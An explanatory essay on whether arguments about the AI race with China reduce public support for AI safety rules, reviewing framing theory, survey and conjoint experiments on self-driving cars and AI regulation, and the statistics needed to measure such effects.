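# Does Competitiveness Framing Weaken Public Support for AI Safety Rules?

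## What is a competitiveness frame, and how is its effect measured?

A competitiveness frame is a message that presents a rule in terms of whether it helps or harms the nation's position against rival countries. In American debates about artificial intelligence, the rival is nearly always China, and the rules at issue are binding safety requirements for developers or operators, such as testing before release, incident reporting or human supervision. The argument is that these requirements slow American companies while Chinese companies keep going, so the United States loses its lead. *Will regulating AI let China get ahead* (Phillips, 2026) lists this as the main argument against regulation.

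A fight over a New York bill shows the argument in use. The RAISE Act places safety duties on companies that develop the most advanced AI models. In November 2025, Leading the Future opposed Alex Bores, one of the bill's sponsors in the state legislature, who was running for Congress. Leading the Future is a super PAC, a political committee that can spend without limit on elections. Its backers include OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz. Its leaders said that state laws like the RAISE Act would "open the door for China to win the global race for AI leadership" (Newsio, 2025). At the group's launch that August, they had promised to oppose policies that "enable China to gain global AI superiority" (Fortune, 2025). The White House made much the same case against state AI laws in an executive order, which referred to a "race with adversaries for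 supremacy", as quoted in The New Republic's *The AI Industry Is Spending an Insane Amount*.

Does hearing this argument reliably lower public support for safety requirements? If so, which replies hold up against it, and how long does the effect last?

Election results are a poor guide to the effect of a competitiveness frame. The super PAC Leading the Future spent about $8 million against Bores, according to CNBC, and he lost the primary in June 2026. But the winner, Micah Lasher, had co-sponsored the same bill, the RAISE Act, as Axios' *AI money finds resistance on the campaign trail* (2026) pointed out, and one of the super PAC's leaders has told CNBC that the group supports it. Money, the candidates and many other messages could all have affected the result, so nobody can isolate the effect of the sentence about China. Measuring that effect requires a controlled comparison and a fairly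 exact definition of a frame.

### Two kinds of framing

A frame is a way of presenting an issue that stresses some considerations over others. Researchers have used the word for two different things, and Druckman (2001) gives an example of each. People's opinions about a Ku Klux Klan rally can depend on whether it is presented as a matter of free speech or of public safety. Their preferences among policies to fight a disease can depend on whether the description counts lives saved or lives lost.

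The disease case is an example of equivalency framing, which describes the same facts in different words. If a program will save 200 of 600 people, then 400 will die. Both descriptions are of the same program, so liking it under one and disliking it under the other is hard to defend.

The Klan case is an example of emphasis framing, often called "issue framing", which directs attention to different considerations. A Klan rally raises questions of both free speech and public order, and neither description implies the other. Slothuus (2008), in *More Than Weighting Cognitive Importance*, doubts that politicians and reporters would ever confine themselves to logically equivalent wordings. This doubt is understandable because they want to tell people what the issue is about.

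Competitiveness framing is a type of emphasis framing. Replacing "95% of models pass the test" with "5% of models fail it" rewords the same information, while replacing "this rule requires a test before release" with "this rule will let China catch up" introduces a prediction that may be right or wrong. Someone who turns against a rule after hearing that prediction has not necessarily been mistaken or tricked, and has learned something if the prediction is sound. A measured effect shows that the argument persuades people, but surveys cannot supply the facts about rules and AI competition needed to judge whether it should.

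### How a message changes an attitude

The usual tool for thinking about emphasis framing is the expectancy-value model, which Dennis Chong and James Druckman set out in their 2007 review *Framing Theory*. It treats an attitude as a weighted sum:

attitude = sum of (evaluation × weight)

Each consideration has an evaluation, which is how good or bad the rule looks in that respect, and a weight, which is how much the consideration matters to the person. The weights add up to one. Suppose someone thinks a testing rule does a lot for safety (+4) but somewhat harms the country's competitive position (−2), and gives safety a weight of 0.6 and competitiveness 0.4. Their attitude is the weighted sum, 2.4 − 0.8 = 1.6, which is mild support. If a speech about China then makes competitiveness seem more important and the weights swap, their attitude drops to 1.6 − 1.2 = 0.4, even though their beliefs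 about what the rule does have not changed.

A message can also add a new belief about consequences without changing the weights. Someone who accepts that "this rule will cost us the lead" may lower their competitiveness evaluation from −2 to −5. With the old weights, the sum is 2.4 − 2.0, again 0.4.

| Situation | Safety | Competitiveness | Attitude |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before any message | +4 × 0.6 | −2 × 0.4 | 1.6 |
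| Message swaps the weights | +4 × 0.4 | −2 × 0.6 | 0.4 |
| Message supplies a worse belief | +4 × 0.6 | −5 × 0.4 | 0.4 |
| Message says the rule helps the country compete | +4 × 0.6 | +2 × 0.4 | 3.2 |

A survey that asks only about support would find the same drop whether the frame made people give safety less weight or made them expect the rule to set the country back more. The two cases call for different replies. If people give safety less weight, they need a reason to care about it again. Telling them that the rule sets the country back only a little won't help, because they already think so. If their expectation has changed instead, the useful reply is to dispute the prediction. Reminding them that safety matters won't help, because they still care about it as much as before. Senator Mark Warner disputes the prediction in this way, arguing that the country can make AI safer and still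 keep up with China (PBS News, 2026).

The last row of the table is a bolder reply, which accepts that there is a race but argues that safety rules help a country compete. At a Senate hearing in June 2026, lawmakers of both parties warned that the United States could lose its edge to China unless it strengthened its safeguards, according to IANS's *AI race with China takes centre stage in US Senate hearing* (2026). That is also a competitiveness frame, so the term covers arguments for regulation as well as against it.

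People do not think in these numbers, and the scale is arbitrary, but there is decent evidence that both routes exist. In *Media Framing of a Civil Liberties Conflict and Its Effect on Tolerance*, Nelson, Clawson and Oxley (1997) showed participants one of two local news stories about a Klan rally. Those who saw the rally framed as a free speech issue expressed more tolerance for the Klan than those who saw it framed as a story about disorder. The framing also changed how important public order values seemed to participants. It did not change how readily ideas of free speech or public order came to mind, which counts against the simpler theory that a frame works by making some ideas easier to recall. A second experiment, with a simulated electronic news service, gave the same result.

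The same three researchers wanted to keep the word "framing" for messages that change how much weight people give a consideration. *Toward a Psychology of Framing Effects* distinguishes this from traditional persuasion, which changes beliefs. On their usage, "this rule will cost us the lead" would often be plain persuasion. Slothuus objects that one news story can have either effect, depending on who reads it. *Ex-White House ‘AI czar’ warns US could lose AI race to China* (Moriarty, 2026) reports a claim by David Sacks, the former "AI czar", that overregulation could make America lose a lead of six to nine months. The claim reminds a viewer who already worries about China of something important. Another viewer might learn from it that the lead is so short, or that rules have anything to do with it. It seems perverse to call the message a frame for only the first viewer, and the broader usage,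 which covers both effects, is better for studying political arguments as people actually make them.

To test this, Slothuus gave Danish students a newspaper article about a real proposal to cut welfare benefits after six months. One version carried the headline "More people to be forced into jobs", the other "New bill creates more poverty". Both versions gave the same facts about the bill and mentioned both sides' arguments, so they differed mostly in emphasis. The articles changed how much weight readers gave to providing an incentive to work, as well as the content of their beliefs about whether people on welfare were to blame for having no job. Readers with moderate political knowledge responded in both ways, while the best-informed changed only their weights. The articles had no effect on the least informed or on people with strong views on equality.

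The volunteers were young and mostly left-leaning, and the subject was welfare, so the pattern may not carry over to AI. Still, Lecheler and de Vreese's *News framing and public opinion* (2012) also found both routes among 1,537 people, with the change in beliefs more prominent. If the same is true of competitiveness, replies that dispute the prediction deserve at least as much attention as replies that say "safety first".

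### Four ways to measure the effect

The cleanest way to measure the frame's effect is a randomized experiment with a control group. The researcher randomly splits a sample in two, gives one group the competitiveness argument and the other an unrelated text or nothing, then asks everyone the same question. Because the split is random, the groups should be alike on average in age, party and everything else. The gap between their answers is the treatment effect, and if it is larger than chance would produce, it must come from the text.

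A control group lets researchers measure the effect of each frame separately. In the Danish experiment, support for the welfare cut averaged 0.55 among readers of the jobs article and 0.36 among readers of the poverty article, on a scale from 0 to 1. Those two figures alone don't show whether the jobs article raised support, the poverty article lowered it, or both. The control group, who read about international terrorism, averaged 0.44, so the jobs article raised support by 0.11 and the poverty article lowered it by 0.08. The evidence for the poverty effect is weaker than it looks, because Slothuus used a one-sided test, which counts only movement in the predicted direction. Under the more common two-sided test, the result would narrowly miss the usual threshold for statistical significance. An AI study that compares a China message with a safety message, and has no control group, can't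 separate their effects either.

A framing experiment can show that a particular text changed its participants' views at one moment. It does not show how the argument affects opinion over a campaign, when opponents respond and most people are paying only partial attention. It also cannot remove the effects of pretreatment, the exposure people had before the study began. By late 2026, Americans who follow the news at all have probably heard the China argument many times.

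In a conjoint experiment, respondents see two policy packages side by side and pick one. Each package has several features, such as who enforces the rules, whether testing is mandatory and how far ahead of China the country stays, and a computer sets each feature at random. After thousands of choices, the researcher can compare how often respondents pick packages with a given feature. If they pick packages with mandatory testing 58% of the time and packages without it 42% of the time, mandatory testing raises a package's chance of being picked by 16 percentage points, averaged over the other features.

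*Governing Artificial Intelligence* (2026) used this design in seven countries, including the United States and China. Respondents in every country preferred rules that put safety ahead of innovation, and on average they did so regardless of the AI application. These results are useful evidence about priorities, but they don't show how people weigh safety against a lead over a rival. Someone may care little about slower innovation and still mind very much if China takes the lead. Conjoint experiments also present the trade-off as given, so they show how much people would mind if a rule caused their country to lose its lead, but not whether an argument could convince them that it would. The averages may also differ from what most people prefer, because a minority with very firm preferences can outweigh a larger group that barely cares.

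Another method is the forced-choice poll question, which makes people pick between two positions: the government should set strict safety rules even if development slows, or the country should move quickly to stay ahead of China. With a good sample, pollsters can learn how the public divides between those two statements. They cannot tell whether mentioning China changed anyone's answer, because no group answered without it. The question also forces a choice on people who would like both, and small changes in the wording of either statement can shift the split, which is one reason polls on the subject disagree. A pollster can easily turn the question into an experiment by giving a random half of the sample a version that doesn't mention China.

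The fourth method is to ask the same people again after they have heard an argument. Campaign pollsters like it because it shows who changed their answers, and comparing each person with their own earlier answer makes the estimate more precise. But being asked twice can also affect answers. People may think harder the second time, guess what the interviewer wants, or stick to their first answer to avoid looking fickle. Slothuus combined the method with random assignment and left five to 14 days between sessions. Support rose from 0.44 to 0.54 among readers of the jobs article and from 0.42 to 0.44 in the control group. Subtracting the control group's increase leaves an effect of 0.08. Without a control group, the estimate would have been 0.10. People can also drop out between sessions, as 90 did in the Danish study.

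### How many people it takes

Suppose an experiment has two groups of 1,000 people. In the control group, 70% support a rule that AI developers must test their models before release. In the other group, which first reads that the rule would help China, 65% support it. The estimated effect is −5 percentage points. Researchers would then check how easily chance alone could produce a difference that large.

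The standard error, which measures how much the estimate would bounce around if one repeated the study with new samples, is

√(0.70 × 0.30 / 1,000 + 0.65 × 0.35 / 1,000) ≈ 0.021, or about 2.1 points.

The 95% confidence interval extends 1.96 standard errors on either side of the estimate, from roughly −9 to −1. Because the interval excludes zero, most researchers would call the effect statistically significant. But it includes both a drop in support large enough to worry a bill's sponsor and one too small to notice.

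A second problem is that a study of this size may miss a real effect. If the true drop is five points, 1,000 people per group will give a significant result only about two times in three. Reaching 80%, the conventional target for statistical power, takes about 1,370 per group. For a true drop of two points it takes about 8,400, which is beyond the budget of most survey experiments. A null result from a small study is therefore weak evidence that the argument has no effect. An estimate of −2 with the same standard error has a confidence interval from about −6 to +2, so a five-point drop is still possible.

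Measuring whether a message affects some groups more than others is harder still. If the sample is half Republican and half Democratic, the standard error of the difference in effect between the parties is about 4.2 points, twice that of the effect in the whole sample. If the message lowered support by five points among Republicans and not at all among Democrats, that difference would usually be indistinguishable from noise.

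Yes-or-no questions can also miss changes in how strongly people support a rule. The imaginary person in the table above went from 1.6 to 0.4, most of the way to indifference, but would have told a pollster "support" both times. A seven-point scale would be more likely to detect the change.

### Support for what?

In September 2026 Dario Amodei, head of the AI company Anthropic, called for the industry to slow down so that safety measures could catch up. A reporter then asked President Trump whether the industry should slow down or be regulated. Trump replied that the United States was ahead of China and said, "I want to keep it that way because whoever wins AI wins" (Superville and Tang, 2026, *Trump downplays the need to check AI development*). The reporter had asked about two different policies, and Trump responded to both by talking about competition with China. On the same occasion,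 he granted that some regulation was needed.

Surveys run these things together as well. Four outcomes need separate questions:

| Outcome | A question that measures it | Where the China argument pushes |
|---|---|---|
| Support for a specific safety rule | Should developers have to test models before release? | Down, if people believe the rule costs the lead |
| Willingness to slow development | Should companies build more powerful AI more slowly? | Down, and more directly |
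| Support for spending to stay ahead | Should the government put more money into AI research? | Up |
| Approval of the technology | Is AI on the whole good or bad for the country? | Unclear |

Someone can hold a strong view on one of these and the opposite view on another without contradiction. Senator John Hickenlooper of Colorado wants both to race China and to regulate the most advanced models like nuclear weapons and airplanes, according to Gioino's summary in *Newly reelected Sen. John Hickenlooper sketches Democrats' AI line* (2026). A survey respondent with those views would favor both spending and the rule, but if asked to choose between "safety" and "staying ahead of China", they could express only one of the two views.

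People most often confuse slowing AI down with safety rules. A pause delays development by design, so its link to the race is hard to deny. A duty to report incidents may cause almost no delay, so a message about China has to persuade people that it would. One would therefore expect the argument to reduce support for pauses more than for reporting duties, and an experiment that measures only support for "slowing AI down" may overstate the effect on support for an ordinary safety bill. Wording also matters within the first row, because people tend to answer general questions about policy differently from specific ones. Support for "regulating AI" only roughly predicts support for a testing requirement with a named agency and a fine.

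Approval of the technology is an even less direct measure of support for safety rules. Many people like flying and also want every aircraft inspected. A message that makes people prouder of American AI might not change their view of testing, or might even strengthen their support for it if they come to think the technology is important enough to get right.

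## What do experiments on self-driving cars show?

Americans were arguing about rules for self-driving cars well before most of them had heard of AI safety. The House of Representatives passed a bill on the cars in 2017, five years before ChatGPT came out. Researchers have therefore had time to study how people react to arguments about the technology, but many measured approval of the cars or willingness to ride in one, and fewer asked about rules.

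### Permission to test on public roads

The study closest to the China argument is Hemesath and Tepe's *Framing the approval to test self-driving cars on public roads* (2023), which examined how safety and competitiveness affect citizens' agreement to road tests. Supporters and opponents of an AI bill argue over the same two considerations. But agreeing to a road test means letting a company do something, while supporting a safety requirement means setting conditions on how the company does it.

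Suppose a voter hears that her country's carmakers will fall behind unless they can test on real streets. She may become more willing to allow the tests but still want a trained driver behind the wheel and a public report on every crash. Her support for such safety rules might even rise, because she now expects to meet these cars on her way to work.

Any effect of competitiveness framing on agreement to road tests therefore can't be assumed to apply to support for a rule about how to run them. It is better evidence about willingness to slow development, since a country that refuses road tests delays the technology. Researchers could measure support for such a rule by also asking, after the same message, whether a trained driver should have to be in the car during tests.

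### Which rules people prefer

The same two researchers later studied the rules themselves. Hemesath and Tepe (2024), in *Multidimensional preference for technology risk regulation*, ran a conjoint experiment with 1,188 people in the United States, 1,135 in Japan and 1,174 in Germany. The invented sets of rules for self-driving cars varied on six points:

| Feature | What it covers |
|---|---|
| Product safety | How strict the standards are compared with those for conventional cars |
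| Regulatory oversight | Which body approves the cars |
| Legal liability | Who answers for accidents that the autopilot causes |
| Ethical prioritization | Whose safety comes first |
| Data protection | What happens to the data that the cars collect |
| Human supervision | Whether the driver has to supervise the autopilot |

In all three countries, people preferred stricter safety standards and more legal responsibility for manufacturers. *Multidimensional Preferences for Regulating Self-Driving Cars*, a conference paper by Hemesath and Tepe on the same experiment, puts more emphasis on supervision. Respondents in every country strongly preferred rules that require a human to supervise the car at all times.

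According to the conference paper, the countries differed on who should approve the cars. Japanese and German respondents preferred public authorities, while Americans showed the strongest preference for an independent expert body. The 2024 article reports no systematic differences between the countries, though it mentions some cultural differences over privacy and ethical priorities. Both findings can be true, because people can disagree about who should approve a car and still agree on how safe it has to be.

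It is plausible but unproven that the American preference for experts extends to AI. If it does, a poll question about testing by a federal agency would understate support for testing, because some respondents would be rejecting the agency. If a pollster added a sentence about China to that question, the poll would measure the sentence's effect on a mixture of attitudes toward testing and toward the agency.

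Political beliefs and attitudes to technology made little difference to what people preferred. This is a little surprising for the United States, where one might expect conservatives to want looser rules. At least in this experiment, no large bloc of voters favored looser rules before being given a reason to.

None of the experiment's six features was about cost, delay or the country's position against foreign carmakers, so respondents could choose stricter standards without giving up any of these. They also had to choose one of two sets of rules, even if they wanted no special rules at all. The results are good evidence that people prefer strict rules to lax ones when other things are equal, but opponents of safety rules argue that they aren't. To test how much that matters, researchers would need to add a seventh feature, such as how many years the country's carmakers end up behind their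 foreign rivals. They could then work out how long a lag would cancel the appeal of a stricter standard.

### When danger and jobs compete

Shirley Ho, a professor of communication at Nanyang Technological University (NTU) in Singapore, led an experiment that showed the same people opposing messages about driverless vehicles. The 1,006 participants read positive or negative blog posts about safety, jobs and the economy, or the data that the vehicles collect. Tech Xplore (2021) reported that the team took these three themes from an analysis of news reports published between 2015 and 2020 in *The Straits Times*, a Singapore newspaper. Singaporeans might therefore come across these arguments in everyday life. Some participants probably already had, which may have weakened the effects.

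People held less favorable attitudes toward self-driving cars after reading about their dangers, even if they also saw a positive post, according to NTU Singapore's *Safety concerns determine level of public support for driverless vehicles* (2021). One positive post said the cars could create many high-paying jobs, and another described how they could use data to make life more convenient, for example by remembering a passenger's schedule.

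Ho's *What shapes our views of self-driving vehicles* also reports that messages pointing the same way produced stronger attitudes, while contradictory messages left people more neutral. Safety messages had a stronger effect than economic ones. The weighted sum from the expectancy-value model shows how both effects can occur together. Suppose a reader rates the vehicles −4 on safety and +4 on jobs, and gives safety a weight of 0.7 and jobs 0.3. The attitude is −2.8 + 1.2 = −1.6, which is much closer to neutral than −4 but still negative because safety has more weight.

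Ho found that the danger message prevailed over good news on other subjects, but it might not prevail over good news about safety, such as a record of millions of miles without a serious crash. This matters for AI because a company that opposes a testing requirement can argue both that its models are already safe and that China is catching up. Ho's result applies only to the second argument.

It is also uncertain how well this finding applies to the China argument. The post about high-paying jobs was an economic message that didn't mention a rival. When American politicians warn about China, many of them mean military power as well as jobs, and a listener who is afraid of Chinese weapons may hear the warning as a safety message. The warning could then stay more persuasive alongside talk of dangerous AI than the jobs post did alongside talk of dangerous cars. But it could also be less persuasive,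 because China is far away and losing a technological lead is a more abstract harm than a crash. I can't predict the result with any confidence, but an experiment would answer the question.

Economic arguments can also backfire. *Americans don't just fear driverless cars will crash* (2026), a national survey by UC San Diego, found that about 85% of respondents said widespread use of driverless cars would destroy jobs in ride-hailing and delivery. More than 46% thought they would widen the income gap, and about 6% thought they would narrow it. People who expect to lose from a technology have less reason to care whether their country leads in it, and a message about winning the race might remind them of those losses.

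General approval of self-driving cars does seem easy to change. In *Advancing Transportation Equity and Safety Through Autonomous Vehicles*, 26.4% of American adults supported automated vehicles at the start of a survey. Support was 49.7% after they read about using the vehicles to transport older adults, 50.5% after they read about transporting people with low incomes who had trouble getting around, and 54.3% after they read about transporting people with impaired vision. These shifts of 23 to 28 points are much larger than the five-point effects that framing researchers worry about missing. But the same people answered before and after, with no control group, and the later questions described particular uses, so respondents may have supported those uses without changing their minds about automated vehicles in general.

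Wording alone can also affect people's willingness to use self-driving cars. The survey in *Trolleys, crashes, and perception* gave participants six descriptions of autonomous cars based on real-world data, two neutral, two positive and two negative. The cars performed about equally well in every description, yet people's stated likelihood of using one changed noticeably with the wording. The researchers compared each answer with the one before it, so some of the change could reflect the order of the descriptions or the added information.

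These experiments don't show that support for rules is as easy to shift as approval. Ho writes that framing effects on attitudes don't last and that new information easily challenges them, so the shifts in approval may also be brief.

### Can a safety rule make people more comfortable?

If public distrust is what holds back driverless cars, a safety rule that reassures people could speed up their adoption, although opponents of such rules usually see them as slowing the technology. Distrust is widespread. In YouGov's *Driverless Cars* (2026), a May poll of 1,112 American adults, 61% thought a car driven by an average person was safer, and 11% thought a driverless one was. UC San Diego found that more than 60% of Americans would probably or definitely avoid riding in a driverless car.

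An experiment published in 2025 tested whether new rules would change how comfortable people are with self-driving vehicles. Researchers randomly divided 1,412 American adults into groups. One group imagined that the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration, the federal agency that regulates car safety, required vehicles to show a visible signal whenever they were driving themselves. Another imagined that drivers had to pass a periodic certification to prove they understood what the technology could and couldn't do. A third group imagined both rules, and a control group heard of no new rule. Everyone then said how comfortable they were with letting self-driving vehicles operate on public roads, in their own city and on freeways.

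The table shows the estimated effects compared with the control group, after adjusting for differences such as income and education. The researchers counted people who lean toward a party as members of it.

| Rule and outcome | Democrats | Republicans |
|---|---|---|
| Signal: trust in the agency | +0.21 | +0.90 |
| Signal: trust in the technology | −0.27 | −0.03 |
| Signal: comfort with the vehicles | −0.07 | +0.58 |
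| Certification: trust in the agency | +0.06 | +0.56 |
| Certification: comfort with the vehicles | +0.15 | +0.39 |

The signal made Republicans more comfortable with the vehicles and had no clear effect on Democrats. According to the researchers, this is because the signal works partly as a warning. A flashing light shows other drivers that the agency is paying attention, but it also suggests that the car needs watching, much as a student-driver sign does. Democrats trusted the technology more to begin with, so they had more trust to lose. Republicans gained a good deal of trust in the agency and lost almost none in the technology.

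Certification doesn't suggest this about the car. It added 0.33 to trust that other drivers would use the technology responsibly, and it raised comfort in both parties. The evidence for Democrats is weak, though, because the p-value (the probability of a result at least this far from zero if the rule had no effect) was 0.096, above the usual cutoff of 0.05.

The researchers also concluded that certification had a stronger effect on Republicans than on Democrats. That goes further than the numbers allow. Working back from the published p-values, the standard errors are about 0.09 for Democrats and 0.14 for Republicans. If the two estimates are roughly independent, the standard error of the difference is

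√(0.09² + 0.14²) ≈ 0.17

The difference is 0.24, or about 1.4 standard errors, which chance could easily produce. The party difference for the signal is 0.65, which is much harder to attribute to chance.

Requiring both the signal and certification raised acceptance across the whole population more than either rule did alone. This is evidence against the assumption that each additional rule makes a technology look more dangerous. A rule restricting self-driving to daytime hours had effects similar to those of the signal, although it would cost companies a large part of their business, unlike a light on the roof.

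The researchers chose the signal and certification from policies suggested by 19 police officers and three injury lawyers, who were asked what would make the public more accepting of the vehicles. Members of this group then rated the ideas, and these two were among the favorites, so they were more likely to increase acceptance than a typical safety requirement. A rule about record-keeping, for example, might not reassure anyone.

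The explanation based on trust is also less certain than the effects on comfort. Random assignment shows that imagining a rule changed people's answers, but not that greater trust in the agency made them more comfortable. The same survey measured both trust and comfort, and people who felt better about the vehicles for some other reason might also have reported more trust.

Most importantly, participants imagined a rule that was already in force. Nobody asked whether they supported it or told them, as an opponent might, that it would hand the market to China. The experiment measured how a rule affects approval of the technology, not support for the rule itself. It is most useful for the reply that safety rules help a country compete, because it provides some evidence that rules can increase public acceptance of the technology, at least for two carefully chosen rules and more clearly among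 Republicans.

### From cars to AI

The preference for strict standards probably carries over to AI. Respondents in the seven-country AI experiment described earlier also put safety ahead of innovation, so two research teams have found similar preferences for two different technologies. A message about China therefore has to change a preference people already hold, which is harder than confirming a doubt. It could still work, because neither experiment made people choose between safety and a lead over a rival.

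The findings on comfort apply less well to AI safety rules. Drivers already know about licenses and hazard lights, so they can picture what a similar rule for self-driving cars would do. Most people can't picture a laboratory testing an AI model before release, or a company sending an incident report to a regulator, in the same way. Such rules would reassure them only if they heard about the rules and believed they worked. The closest AI equivalent of the signal may be a label on a chatbot or on AI-generated text, which could have the same side effect of making the product look less trustworthy.

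Another difference is that people who share a road with a driverless car can imagine being hit by it, which may be one reason the danger message did so well in Singapore. Some of the harms that AI safety rules address are just as concrete, but others are unfamiliar or disputed even among experts. A warning about them might carry less weight against the China argument than a warning about crashes would, or it might carry more because the possible harm is so much larger.

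Results about self-driving cars can't show how much the China argument changes support for an AI rule, but vehicle researchers already use most of the simple design needed to measure it. *Risk Perception of Autonomous Driving*, an experiment registered in 2024, gives two groups different information about the risks of autonomous cars and gives a control group none. Its main outcomes include acceptance of policy. A version that replaced the risk information with an argument about China, and the policy with a testing requirement for AI, would address the question directly.

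## Does the race with China lower support for AI safety rules in experiments?

The closest thing to a test is a June 2018 experiment reported in *AI policy and U.S.-China relations* (Zhang and Dafoe, 2019), in which 2,000 Americans read about an AI arms race between the United States and China. An article urging the United States to stay ahead changed their answers about military spending and cooperation with China very little, but they were not asked about rules for American AI companies. Later experiments come closer to measuring support for such rules, but they leave out the argument about China.

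### Staying ahead or avoiding a war

The questionnaire in *Appendix B* is dated, since a pop-up note introduces OpenAI as a non-profit that seeks to develop safe AI. For the arms-race experiment, everyone first read that leading analysts believed an "AI arms race" was beginning, in which the United States and China were investing billions of dollars in AI for surveillance, autonomous weapons, cyber operations, propaganda and military command. The researchers then randomly divided people into four groups of about 500. The control group read nothing more, and each of the other groups read a short article.

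In the stay-ahead article, military and tech leaders called for much more government investment in AI research and for partnerships with American companies, particularly on military AI. In a leaked memo, a senior National Security Council official compared China's efforts to the Manhattan Project, which built the first atomic bomb.

The war-risk article warned that both countries might rush to deploy military AI they could not fully understand or control, and that accidents could escalate to nuclear weapons. It ended with Elon Musk's warning that competition between nations over AI was the most likely cause of a third world war. The common-humanity article had the same paragraph about accidents but ended with the physicist Stephen Hawking, who thought AI could be a catastrophe for civilization but could also do good if managed properly.

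Everyone then rated two statements on a scale from −2 (strongly disagree) to +2 (strongly agree), or answered "don't know". One was that the United States should invest more in military AI so as not to fall behind China, even if that made the arms race worse. The other was that the United States should work hard to cooperate with China, for example on common safety standards, even if that meant giving up some advantages.

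| Article | Agree: invest more in military AI | Agree: cooperate with China |
|---|---|---|
| None (control) | 49.4% | 48.5% |
| Stay ahead of China | 47.8% | 45.9% |
| Risk of war | 46.1% | 50.3% |
| Common humanity | 49.7% | 51.2% |

The stay-ahead article didn't increase support for military investment, even though it argued for exactly that. Agreement was 1.6 points lower than in the control group, with a 95% confidence interval of roughly −8 to +5. (The intervals here are approximate because they ignore the survey weights.)

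The article's effect on support for cooperation matters more for safety rules, because cooperation could include common safety standards. Agreement was 2.6 points lower than in the control group, with an interval of roughly −9 to +4. With 500 people per group, the experiment couldn't distinguish between no effect and a drop large enough to worry anyone trying to negotiate those standards.

### What the 27% measures

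The war-risk article lowered the share who agreed with military investment by only 3.3 percentage points, from 49.4% to 46.1%. Zhang and Dafoe report a 27% decrease in agreement, but this does not mean that agreement fell by 27 points or that more than a quarter of supporters changed their minds.

The 27% makes sense as a relative fall in the average score. Suppose everyone who answered "don't know" gets the average score of the whole sample, about 0.55. The control group then averages 0.613 and the war-risk group 0.446, so the relative fall is

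(0.613 − 0.446) / 0.613 ≈ 0.27

This is a reconstruction from the published percentages, but it matches the reported figure. Readers can check it against the full survey data, which Zhang and Dafoe (2019) link to in Appendix A.

The absolute fall is 0.17 points, or about 4% of the scale's four-point range. The fall looks large as a percentage of the control group's average only because that average was fairly close to zero. If it had been 0.1, the same fall would have been about 170%. In their *Executive summary*, the researchers write that the article "slightly decreases" support, which describes the effect better than the percentage does.

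The average also reflects changes that don't show up in the share of people who agree. Opposition to military investment was higher in the war-risk group than in the control group (19.8% versus 13.8%), and strong agreement was lower (18.3% versus 23.4%). Probably some people still agreed but less strongly, and others moved from neutral to opposed.

Even this modest effect is uncertain. The confidence interval for the fall is roughly 0.03 to 0.30, with a p-value of about 0.02. But three articles and two statements make six comparisons. If none of the articles had any effect and the comparisons were independent, the chance of at least one p-value below 0.05 would be

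1 − 0.95⁶ ≈ 26%

The common-humanity article is another reason for doubt, because it described the same danger in the same words, yet its readers supported military investment almost exactly as much as the control group did. Musk's line about a third world war may explain the whole difference, but chance seems at least as likely to have exaggerated the result.

### What the experiment leaves open

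The control group had also read that an arms race was beginning, so the experiment measured what each article added to that news rather than the effect of hearing about the race in the first place. The statement about investment also mentioned falling behind China, so even people who had skipped the opening paragraph would have had the rivalry in mind when they answered.

One statement was about military spending to stay ahead and the other was about foreign policy, cooperation with China, so neither was about a domestic safety requirement. Someone who distrusts Beijing might reject cooperation and still want American companies to test their models. In the same survey, 84% of those who rated the statement that AI requires careful management agreed with it, far more than supported either policy on China.

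Answers to the two China statements were almost unrelated, with a correlation of −0.05. People who wanted cooperation were about as likely as anyone else to want more military investment. Only the war-risk group agreed significantly more with cooperation than with investment. Most respondents apparently saw no conflict between the two policies, and the stay-ahead article called for more investment without mentioning any trade-off.

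When opponents say that a safety rule will make the United States lose its lead, they give people who want both the rule and the lead a reason to choose between them. The stay-ahead article didn't include this claim, which is the part of the argument most likely to reduce support for safety rules, so the article's weak effect is not very reassuring for supporters.

The argument might also reach people who don't think the United States is ahead. Zhang and Dafoe asked a random half of their sample to rate American AI research and the other half to rate China's. About 46% rated American research above average or best in the world, compared with 53% for China's. More recently, Pew Research Center's *What Americans think about the global AI race* (2026) found that three times as many Americans thought China was more advanced in AI as thought the United States was. Many voters may therefore doubt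 that the United States has a lead to lose, but might believe a warning that it will never catch up.

### Safety against innovation in seven countries

Magnus Lundgren and Jonas Tallberg measured preferences about rules more directly in *Governing Artificial Intelligence*, posted in July 2026. In December 2025, they ran a conjoint experiment with 14,239 people, at least 2,000 in each country. Each participant compared nine pairs of proposals for regulating AI in the workplace, policing and warfare. The proposals varied in whether they aimed to strengthen people's safety or technological innovation, whether governments or technology firms would write the rules, and whether the rules would be national or international.

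The table shows how many percentage points each feature added to a proposal's chance of being the one people chose.

| Country | Safety rather than innovation | Government rather than firms | International rather than national |
|---|---|---|---|
| United Kingdom | +22.2 | +5.2 | +3.4 |
| Germany | +21.0 | +5.7 | +4.2 |
| United States | +16.8 | +2.8 | +0.4 |
| South Africa | +14.2 | −3.0 | +7.0 |
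| Brazil | +9.3 | −2.6 | +4.6 |
| India | +3.0 | +1.6 | +5.4 |
| China | +1.3 | +10.5 | −4.0 |
| All seven | +12.5 | +2.9 | +2.9 |

Safety came out ahead in all seven countries. The gap was much too large to attribute to chance in five of them, but in India and China it was small and fell just short of statistical significance.

The American figure of 16.8 points understates how often people chose safety, because the two proposals had the same aim in about 43% of pairs. In those pairs, the aim couldn't affect the choice. If *p* is the share who chose safety when the aims differed, then

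0.57 × (2*p* − 1) = 0.168, so *p* ≈ 0.65

Americans chose the safety proposal about 65% of the time when the alternative was innovation. That is a clear majority, but they chose innovation often enough to give opponents of safety rules a substantial minority to try to expand.

Respondents favored safety less strongly when they rated proposals than when they had to choose between them. On a scale from 1 to 7, a safety aim raised the score by only 0.22 across all countries, and even innovation proposals averaged above the midpoint. Most respondents weren't hostile to rules that promote innovation.

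No proposal mentioned a rival. The part of the experiment about warfare comes closest, because before comparing those proposals, everyone read that some people see military AI as a way to gain advantages on the battlefield, while others worry about arms races and human responsibility. The preference for safety was slightly stronger there, at 13.7 points, than for the workplace (12.1) or policing (11.8). We would expect it to be weaker if thinking about military competition made people care less about safety. This is only weak evidence against that effect, because the same introduction also mentioned the dangers, and people may find weapons more frightening than workplace AI.

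The differences between countries also count against the simple view that competition weakens the demand for safety. On this question, Americans answered much more like Germans than like Chinese respondents. If living in a country that is racing for the lead were enough to make people put innovation first, Americans should have been closer to the Chinese. *Governing Artificial Intelligence* suggests that Indian and Chinese respondents care more about growth from technology, which is plausible.

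Americans showed no preference for international rules over national ones. This is slightly surprising if they worry about China, because an international rule could also bind Chinese companies. They may not connect the two issues, or they may doubt that China would comply. The experiment can't distinguish between these explanations because the proposals didn't say which countries would take part.

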